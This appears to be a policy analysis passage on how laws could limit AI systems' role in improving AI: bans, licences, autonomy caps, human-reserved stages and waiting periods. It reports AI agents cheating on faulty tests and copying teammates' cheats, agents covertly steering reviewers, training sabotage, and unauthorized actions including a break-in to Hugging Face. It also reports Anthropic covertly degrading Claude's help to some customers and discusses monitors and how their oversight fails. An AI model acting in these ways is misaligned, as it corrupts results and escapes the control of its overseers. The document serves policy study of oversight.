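The proposals agree only about agents launching a full training run on their own, which no company is known to allow. They are least clear about work that companies do every day.

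### Too broad or too narrow

A ban on any use of AI that helps to improve AI would stop a company from letting an agent speed up a kernel, and its engineers would have to write by hand the code that agents now write for them. The ban might even cover older tools such as compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer. Programmers have long used compilers to build better versions of the same compilers. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition of AI may be too broad, and say that it should not cover spellcheckers.

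An overly broad ban would also be hard to enforce fairly. If every engineer broke the law several times a day, prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge, and reckless engineers might assume that nobody would prosecute them. Cautious engineers might give up harmless tools, because the Sanders and Casar bill carries sentences of up to 20 years in some cases.

A narrow ban, by contrast, can allow what it was meant to prevent. Suppose the law forbids AI systems from developing their successors "without human approval", and a company's agents send 200 research plans a day to one employee. Even if the employee spends an entire eight-hour day reviewing them, each plan gets only 2.4 minutes. The employee relies on summaries the agents wrote, and has to explain to a manager why expensive chips are sitting idle whenever they refuse a plan. The employee signs every plan, but the agents are more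 or less running the research.

A manager might authorise AI agents on Monday to "try anything that raises the score". That is an explicit human instruction, and it could cover a week's work unless the law requires a separate approval for each decision.

A person who chooses between results doesn't always have more control than one who approves the research direction. The person who picks the winner of the thousand experiments may study the results closely, or may take the one that the agents ranked highest. The person who signs off on the agents' research direction may have spent a week arguing with them about it. A rule that allows one arrangement and forbids the other would depend more on job descriptions than on who is in control.

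### Possible repairs

Lawmakers could define the forbidden activity by its effect, so that an agent could speed up a kernel but not make a major advance in training. This targets what people are worried about, but researchers often don't know how much an experiment will improve a model until they have run it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do, but chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities. Small gains also compound. A hundred improvements of 1% each would multiply performance by about 2.7, though none of them would look significant alone. A regulator could measure the combined gain over a year, but that would turn the ban into a limit on the rate of improvement.

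A ban on superintelligence is an extreme case of this approach, because a breach might be impossible to prove until the dangerous system exists. Sanders and Casar would have their proposed agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy it. The draft treaty handles this better by automatically treating any unauthorised development that exceeds its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the training run.

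Another fix is to define the activity by who decides, which most directly addresses the loss of human control. The law could require that the person approving a run see the code, the data and the expected result, and have the authority to refuse. Regulators could then test whether that person reviews plans carefully by mixing flawed plans in with the real ones. An employee who approved every flawed plan would clearly not be providing much of a check. Never refusing a real plan is weaker evidence of poor review, since the agents' plans might be good.

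Approval from outside the company would be harder to reduce to a formality. Under the draft treaty, either country's inspectors could stop a run, and they would have little reason to protect the company's schedule. They would also receive all the training code and data. Inspection like this is practical for a few large runs but not for hundreds of daily experiments. Khanna's bill would put independent auditors inside every frontier lab, and they could check a sample of the smaller decisions.

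The law could instead restrict which models a company may use for AI research, for example by allowing agents built on older models but barring the newest model. Logs would record which model did the work, so nobody would have to judge how much a person contributed. But this rule would stop the newest model from speeding up a kernel while still letting older models choose the company's research direction. Developers can also make older models more useful without further training by giving them better tools and instructions.

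A limit on computing power is the easiest kind to measure, and it makes large violations slow to carry out on small, hidden sets of chips. The draft treaty requires monitoring of clusters with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, but about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

A limit on computing power applies equally whether people or AI agents do the research, though. Faster kernels usually let the company finish the same number of operations sooner. Models trained with a given amount of computing power also become more capable as methods improve, so a fixed threshold gets weaker over time.

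The most workable definition probably combines a computing threshold with a rule about who approves training runs. A law could forbid any run above a set size unless a qualified person outside the company has reviewed and approved it. That would stop agents from launching a full run on their own, and would let the reviewer question their research direction before the company spent heavily on it. The company could still let agents speed up kernels and run small experiments. People who believe that small experiments alone could produce a dangerous breakthrough would need to restrict research as well, and accept the more intrusive inspections needed to enforce those limits.

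### What "unapproved" does to a ban

"Forbidden unless approved" and "allowed if approved" describe the same rule, so a ban on unapproved self-improvement is a licensing system, however strict its supporters want it to be. Companies can carry on much as before if the agency approves nearly every application, but the system works like a complete ban if it approves none.

Under Khanna's bill, the agency that could approve self-improvement would also license the training and deployment of models. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but after the pause, companies could build or sell other advanced AI with a charter from the new department. The draft treaty would limit runs to 10²⁴ operations, but its technical body could allow larger ones for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

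Licensing can still be very strict, because the activity stays illegal until the government acts. If Congress never funded the Department of Artificial Intelligence, the Sanders and Casar pause could continue indefinitely, even if most lawmakers had expected it to last a year.

A licensing law also has to specify how companies get approvals, when those approvals lapse, and what each one covers. Stan reports that under Khanna's bill an agency would approve "the activity", which could mean one training run or a company's whole research programme. If it meant the whole programme, the company's AI agents could launch full training runs on their own under a valid licence.

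## Can the share of research done by AI agents be capped?

Unlike a licence, an autonomy cap would let a company automate up to a set share of its research without asking permission. No company or government appears to have adopted one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much their agents do, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. Anyone setting a level would first have to decide what total the percentage is measured against.

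### A share of what?

The share of work that agents do at leading companies depends on how it is measured. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code but, at last count, led only 26% of its research. At OpenAI, agents put in about 85% of the hours, based on its ratio of agent to human workdays. A 50% cap might forbid what Anthropic does now if it applied to merged code, but leave plenty of room if it applied to the share of research that agents lead.

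Hours and volume of text are poor measures of agents' share of research because agents produce so much. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading the output full-time would take one person at least 3,500 years. At any company that uses agents heavily, their share of hours or text will soon be close to 100%, even if people direct them closely.

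Counting tasks comes closer to measuring autonomy. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates each on the six-level scale that Anthropic uses. A cap could limit the share of tasks that AI leads or does autonomously.

Epoch AI calls these ratings "quite subjective", and a list of tasks also goes out of date. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings for each other, but AI agents may not need to. If agents do research in ways that look nothing like human research, a list based on human jobs could miss that work. Someone would also have to decide whether writing a memo should count as much as spotting a fault in a training run.

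A cap on agents' share of decisions has a similar problem. An agent makes thousands of small choices a day, such as which file to open, while a manager might decide once a month whether to start a large training run. Agents would make nearly all the decisions by number even if people made every important one. A regulator could count only important decisions, but once it had listed them, it might as well reserve them for people.

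### What companies could measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 ways to track automation and its effects. They did not propose a cap, but they hoped the measurements would help governments decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement, which is much the same as capping the share of research done by AI.

| Metric | What it shows | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
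|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether models could do the work | Companies and outside testers | Real research is messier, and test answers can leak into training data |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Companies and research groups | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Staged sabotage | How often oversight catches an agent told to subvert research | Companies | Agents might never try this unprompted |
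| Misalignment tests | How much oversight agents need | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
| Computing efficiency | How much less computing power the same performance takes each year | Companies, or outsiders using existing data | Gains may come from larger training runs |
| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI speeds them up | Companies, using outsiders' questions | People misjudge their own productivity |
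| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes training runs and releases | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from doing research to supervising it | Companies, using outsiders' software | Time spent reviewing says little about attention |
| Defects in AI-generated work | How often errors get past review | Companies | Companies define defects differently and miss some |
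| Subversion incidents | How often agents undermine real research | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Agents may hide what they do |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Hiring may rise until AI can do the last human jobs |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to running agents internally | Companies, governments and outside estimators | Customer demand also changes the split |
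| Computing's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from wages to machines | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without approval | Companies | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

Most of these measures would make strange caps. Nobody would want to cap a model's score on a misalignment test, or the number of defects a company finds. The measures that are already shares are easier to cap, but a cap on them could restrict the wrong thing. Suppose a company spends $80 million on computing power for research and $20 million on other research costs, so computing is 80% of its research spending. If it then pays for a $100 million training run, the figure rises to 90%, even though its agents are doing no more of the research. The company could lower the figure again by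 raising salaries.

How researchers spend their time is even harder to interpret. If someone spends all day checking agents' work, that suggests both heavy automation and careful oversight. A cap on supervision time could push the company to check less.

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that the companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Some of the figures would reveal company strategy. Governments could collect those confidentially and publish only industry totals, but they would still need each company's figure to enforce a cap.

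The figures also go out of date quickly. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months, or about four points a month. At that pace, a quarterly report could be 12 points out of date by the time the next one appeared.

### Why the last few points matter most

A small change in the share can also make a very large difference to how fast research goes. Suppose a project takes people one unit of time. Agents then take over a share *s* of the work, measured by how long people would need to do it, and finish that part *k* times as fast. The human part still takes 1 − *s*, and the agents' part takes *s*/*k*. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of:

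1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up part of it. The table gives the speed-up for several values of *s* and *k*.

| Share done by agents | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Agents almost instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
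| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When agents work almost instantly, the human part of the research takes nearly all the time, so halving that part doubles the speed. Raising the agents' share of the work from 95% to 99% makes research five times as fast, while raising it from 40% to 44% makes it only about 7% faster.

The best argument for a low cap is that it limits the speed-up no matter how good the agents become. If people must do half the work, research can't go more than twice as fast, and a regulator doesn't have to predict what next year's models will be able to do. A high cap gives much weaker protection because a small error in measuring the agents' share can greatly change the maximum speed-up. If a company reports that agents do 95% of the work but the true figure is 97%, the maximum is 33-fold instead of 20-fold.

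Companies would also give up more speed by obeying a cap as agents got faster. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the agents never had to wait, the same sessions could finish in a fifth of the time. That speedup would tempt any company to stop waiting for human input if its competitors already had.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice, including limits on computing power. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that can't run any faster on the available chips, the project can at most double in speed, even with no people involved. A shortage of chips could therefore slow research more than a cap would.

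It also assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed. When agents make experiments easier to run, a company may run many more of them, which gives people more results to check. The company might also drop some human steps, which would raise the agents' share without giving them any new work. If the human work is easy to divide, the company could hire more people and finish it sooner.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the cap measures work by how long people would take to do it. If agents do 90% of the tasks but the other 10% make up half the time people would need for all of them, research can at most double in speed. A cap on the share of tasks or code would not reliably limit speed.

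A company could meet a company-wide cap even if agents did all the work on one of its projects. Suppose it has 20 research projects of equal size, and agents do all the work in one and 20% of the work in each of the others. Their overall share is 24%, which is under a 25% cap. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task. A cap on each project would deal with such projects better than a company-wide cap, though companies would then argue about where one project ends and the next begins.

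### Ways round a cap

The easiest way to meet a cap is to add human work instead of removing agents. Suppose agents do 95 days of work and people do five. To get below a 90% cap, a company could give people another six days of work, such as rewriting documentation. As long as nobody has to wait for the documentation, the research goes as fast as before.

A company could also lower the agents' share by changing how it divides work into tasks. If agents do nine tasks out of ten and the company splits the remaining human task into ten smaller ones, the agents' share falls from 90% to 47%. An inspector might find this hard to challenge, because splitting tasks is often sensible. Epoch AI itself split tasks whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times.

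A company could also avoid the cap by using contractors. If a supplier's agents write training data or build test environments, the buyer's records would list a purchase but no agent activity. A regulator could count purchased work toward the cap, but it would then need records from every supplier.

The hardest evasion to detect is token review, in which people approve agents' work without properly examining it, perhaps unintentionally. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. This suggests that review became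 less careful but doesn't prove it, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. They would have to explain its design and what it does, though not why the resulting model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. If they failed, they would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that relied on it, until they could explain it. A team that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything.

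These audits could make a cap much harder to cheat, because work would count as human-directed only if someone could explain it. But people can understand a plan without having had any say in it, so auditors would still need to plant flawed proposals, as regulators might to enforce a ban. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests airport screeners by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray feeds. Companies have let outsiders run such tests on their AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published tests like these of the people who review what the monitors flag.

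### Limiting computing power instead

Chips are easier to count than autonomy is to measure, so a government could limit the computing power that goes into research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out a tentative version for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training new ones.

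The publication rule is meant to spare auditors from deciding which experiments count as safety research. A company could do capability research with the 25%, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results for free. By default, it would have to publish all the results and most of the code. It could withhold code that revealed a model's design, and its researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any progress on capabilities.

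Publishing everything could make the safety research less useful, since companies would avoid experimenting on their best models and methods if competitors could copy them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it only once the rules seemed to produce safety research without much capability research.

Auditors would need extensive access inside each company to check the totals. Companies already track their computing power closely, and Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job sent to a cluster of chips. Auditors could compare those labels with customers' bills and published research. They would also have to watch for companies that sell computing power to a data supplier and then buy the training data it produces, because that research would be recorded as customer use.

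Lifland and colleagues think that auditors working inside the companies would be enough to enforce a cap in the United States. That is plausible if the auditors have legal powers, but voluntary access has fallen short so far. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most extensive outside assessment to date was going to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through. An agreement between countries that don't trust each other would probably also need technical verification. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that none of the technology for this is mature and that perhaps 50 people worldwide are working on it.

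A percentage limit on computing power also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power doubled every nine months, then after three years 5% of the new total would equal 80% of what the company has today. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

These minimums would slow research without keeping people in charge of it, since agents could still do all the research that the remaining 5% allowed. They would also have most of their effect earlier than an autonomy cap would. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak. They think the time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more to help with safety. An autonomy cap would not slow a company until its agents reached the ceiling, and would then slow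 it more as they improved. Someone worried mainly about the final stage of automation therefore has a reason to prefer the autonomy cap, if autonomy can be measured reliably.

### Measuring first

A bill in Congress is meant to get the measurements before anyone sets a limit. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) on August 31. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office presented the bill as a direct response to July's open letter from AI company employees.

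The bill contains no cap. It would change the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tests frontier models before deployment. Each agreement would have to let the agency ask how much the developer had used AI to build the model. The agency could request figures that the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much AI was used "without human review", and an explanation of how the developer made the estimate. The agency would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

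The explanation may be the most useful part, because it would help officials understand why two companies' figures differed. But the bill doesn't define human review, so a company could count a quick click on "approve" as human review. It also doesn't require companies to measure automation in the same way, which a common cap would need. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard that rates automation separately for each type of task. They report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report similar ratings.

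Developers could avoid the bill's requirements by not signing a testing agreement. Harrigan's office emphasised in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that participation would remain voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates. Fist and colleagues also oppose forcing companies to publish automation figures. They want companies to publish the figures voluntarily, but would have the law require disclosures about how companies manage the risks. Voluntary reporting may be enough to follow a trend, but companies might stop reporting once their figures could count against them, as could happen under a ban. The bill could also miss some of the most important models, because a company might never submit a model for testing if it keeps that model for internal use.

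## Which stages of building a model could be kept in human hands?

A cap limits the amount of research AI agents do, but not which parts they do. Lawmakers could instead reserve particular stages for people and put no limit on agents' work in the others.

Anthropic already limits customers' use of its model Claude Fable 5 for some kinds of AI research. The limits cover help with building frontier models, for example with "pretraining pipelines" or the design of AI chips, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. At first, customers got worse help without being told. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic then began openly switching such requests to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public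 model we’ve ever seen*. These limits do not apply to Anthropic's own agents, but they suggest that software can identify some kinds of research work, if imperfectly.

Reserving a stage could mean that people do all the work or only that they make the final choice. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model of the same name, illustrates the difference with 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods, but in 55.4% of all such decisions they chose an option that an agent had proposed. A rule that only people may propose methods would therefore have forbidden more than half of these decisions, while a rule that people must make the final choice would have affected at most 15%.

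### Choosing research directions

A law could require a named person to write down each research question, and what would count as an answer, before agents get any computing power. Agents could still suggest questions. The requirement would keep people in charge of what the company is trying to build and stop agents from starting their own projects, such as research into evading the company's monitors. Inspectors could look for computing jobs that don't belong to any approved question.

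The rule would cause little delay today, because agents are still poor at this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for AI chips to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original paper graded the result.

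They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never started over. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. Both spent less than half of their model budget.

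Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. More recently, METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

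If agents get better at choosing directions, companies will give up more by following a rule that leaves this choice to humans. They would then have the strongest reason to drop the rule just as it began to make a difference.

### Rewards, data and values

People can't write all of a frontier model's training material themselves. Under a workable rule, they would write the scoring rules, approve data sources and check samples, while agents produced most of the material. This would help protect against agents slipping dangerous knowledge or goals into the data, which *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls training sabotage. The company would record who approved each dataset and scoring rule. A breach would show up as data with no approval record, or as scoring code that an agent changed after approval.

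Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision suggests that people can keep control of scoring without giving up much speed. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and AI agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

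The successor's values also depend on the principles it is trained to follow and on how its answers are graded against them. People could write the principles and settle the hard cases without delaying a project much. Grading every answer would take them far longer, so companies use models for it. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned grader could fail to report harmful behaviour in other systems. To catch this, people could grade a random sample themselves and look for a pattern in where their grades differ from the model's. A small sample might miss a rare or subtle bias, though.

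### Launching runs and approving internal use

A company could set up its computing cluster to accept large jobs only with the credentials of an authorised person, who would review the plan first. For a 90-day training run, a two-day review would add about 2% to the total time. The review would be the last chance to stop before a more capable model exists. Job logs would reveal an unapproved run, unless AI agents had split it into many small jobs.

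Someone also needs the power to stop a training run that has already started. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its AI work after incidents in cybersecurity tests, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. So people at a leading company can still halt work, at least for a while.

A rule could also require a person to approve a new model's internal use before the model gets access to the company's code and computing cluster. This would prevent an untested model from working on its successor. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that American and British government testers assessed models only before their public release, by which time a company may already be using them. The rule would delay internal use for as long as the tests took. An inspector could easily prove a breach by comparing the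 approval date with the date of the model's first activity in the logs.

### Judging evaluations

The people who approve training runs and internal use rely on test results, so a flawed evaluation can undermine both decisions. A restriction could require a person to read the evidence behind each safety-critical result and decide whether the model passes. The reading would delay major decisions but not everyday experiments. If the person who signed off on a result couldn't explain it, or had never opened the test transcripts, that would suggest a breach.

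AI reviewers are already useful. When Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which human engineers had missed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same problems as the human graders. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the graders thought were clearly bad, and it mixed the worst flaws in with minor ones. Since both papers were poor, it is unclear whether this reviewer can recognise good work or rejects everything.

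A good reviewer may not be enough when agents can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited cheating on the test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and analysis of each.

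When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A human reviewer who rejected the same code might have prevented no more cheating if other agents could still read it.

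After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did once the record showed that the check had accepted it. A person who keeps control of what counts as accepted work, and fixes a faulty test early, may therefore do more good than one who reviews the results later.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. About 16,000 of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem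 cheated on it. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly between agents, but they didn't measure how often this happens inside AI companies.

### Where speed and irreversibility differ

The stages where AI saves the most time aren't always those where mistakes are hardest to undo. The ratings below are rough, and the first row is there for comparison.

| Stage | Speed that AI adds today | How hard errors are to reverse |
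|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Very high | Usually easy: people can restore the old code or repeat the test |
| Choosing research directions | Low | Fairly easy: people can drop the project |
| Designing rewards and training data | High for data, lower for scoring rules | Hard once a model has trained on them |
| Launching large runs | Low | Moderate: people can delete the model but not recover the cost |
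| Judging evaluations | High for sorting results, lower for final decisions | Hard if a dangerous model passes |
| Shaping the successor's values | High for grading, low for writing principles | Very hard if the model hides the flaw or passes it on |
| Approving internal use | Low | Hard if the model does damage before anyone notices |

Suppose a company takes 300 days to build a model and spends 100 of them on code and experiments (these numbers are invented). Requiring ten human decisions that take two days each would add 20 days, or about 7%. Requiring people to do all the coding and experiments would double the project to 600 days if they took four times as long as AI agents. The second rule would slow the company far more, but it would still let agents grade their successor's values and approve its internal use.

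Lawmakers who mainly want more time should therefore restrict AI's role in running experiments and writing code, or limit the computing power available for that work. Those who mainly want people to stay in control should start by keeping scoring rules, the model's values, safety evaluations and decisions about internal use in human hands. Requiring human approval for large runs as well would take little extra effort. Reserving the choice of research directions for people seems less urgent while agents are bad at it, and people can usually abandon a poor project.

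*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports having people decide when the risk is high or an action is hard to reverse, since they can't approve everything an agent does. It also supports relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Vaid's results are a reason for caution, because agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate succeed. A company would therefore have to test agents in the kind of team they will work in.

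### The "bare minimum" recommendations

Clymer and colleagues tried to work out what meaningful human approval would involve, after the 2024 Beijing statement had called for approval without defining it. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It recommends that developers:

1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems;
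2. detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs;
3. quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities;
4. protect critical software from theft by people or AI systems.

Clymer and colleagues wrote that companies should have the first two measures in place by the time AI agents automate most research and engineering. They defined this as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If half the staff do about half the work, a company reaches that point when agents double its output. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated a fourfold gain. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but the company had plausibly crossed the threshold within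 about a year of the paper's publication. Clymer and colleagues had written that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

The other two measures are due later, by the time AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help and limited computing power. Clymer and colleagues say this may never happen. They also describe both thresholds as tools for communication, and the paper doesn't bind any company.

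Companies have made the most visible progress on detecting misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents, and METR has tested both companies' monitoring systems. But OpenAI's controls didn't prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Human understanding of the work seems to be declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff have "no choice" but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read another's output. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme that makes continued development depend on people showing that they understand the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models might sabotage its work. That is useful evidence, but the report doesn't test what staff understand.

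Reporting to governments is still largely voluntary. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2025 workshop on automated research, says public information about such research is patchy and almost entirely voluntary, and that early transparency laws don't focus on it. OpenAI's confinement of Astra was a step forward on security, but Clymer and colleagues expected protection against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort.

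### Can people follow the work?

A person who can't follow the agents' work may only add delay and take the blame when things go wrong. People are already following less of it. Among 22 people working on Atria Dawn, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks. Many researchers there ran agents in modes that skip requests for permission, because waiting for approval would have stalled long runs. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments per line fell by more than half in just over two years.

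More careful instructions may not help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to "remain aware" of this tendency to over-rely on automation, but knowing about it doesn't always prevent it.

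The objection is strongest against rules that require a person to approve every experiment or code change. It is weaker against rules that require approval only for a few major decisions, because people can refuse permission until someone explains the evidence. The graders in the Kirgis experiment could judge the agents' papers confidently, but they had spent months on the same questions themselves. If people stop doing research, companies may run out of reviewers with that kind of knowledge. So it could be worthwhile to keep some hands-on research for people, even where agents are faster.

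Reviewers can also study a random sample closely instead of skimming everything. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff fail to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling is good at revealing widespread failures of understanding, but it could easily miss one act of sabotage. If agents had sabotaged one project in a thousand, 17 random audits would have a 1.7% chance of including it.

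Slower runs would give people more time for the work that sampling can't cover. Suppose agents finish 200 pieces of work a week and the staff can properly review 20. The company would have to slow the agents tenfold to review everything, but it could review the 20 most consequential pieces without slowing the rest. The flight-crew study suggests that extra time helps only if people use it to check.

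Independent evaluators are another option, and using them needn't take much work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial of their audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting setup. No frontier company has run such a trial. Evaluators often depend on companies for access, which could make them reluctant to report failures. Even with access, their findings can be uncertain. Using internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

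## How long should developers wait before a new model helps build the next?

Once a company has trained a new model, the model can join the agents working on its successor before anyone has had much time to study it. A waiting period keeps the new model out of that work for a set time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project has suggested about nine months.

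### Four versions of the rule

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law on frontier AI, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a halt to AI development, so his rule has to allow some self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

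Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), safety and security researchers can use the model during those days, and Amodei calls the step an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the wait may grow longer.

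Lifland and colleagues proposed the nine-month version in August, along with the minimums for customer use and safety research. Companies could not use a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. In December 2026, they could use only models completed by early March. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February, so the rule would undo a good deal of recent automation.

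*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the mechanics in more detail. The developer would file a hash of the model with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and it changes if the weights change. The developer could then use that exact version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

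| Proposal | Length | What starts the clock | What the new model may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days, possibly longer later | End of training, for a model that advances the frontier | Anything except capability research |
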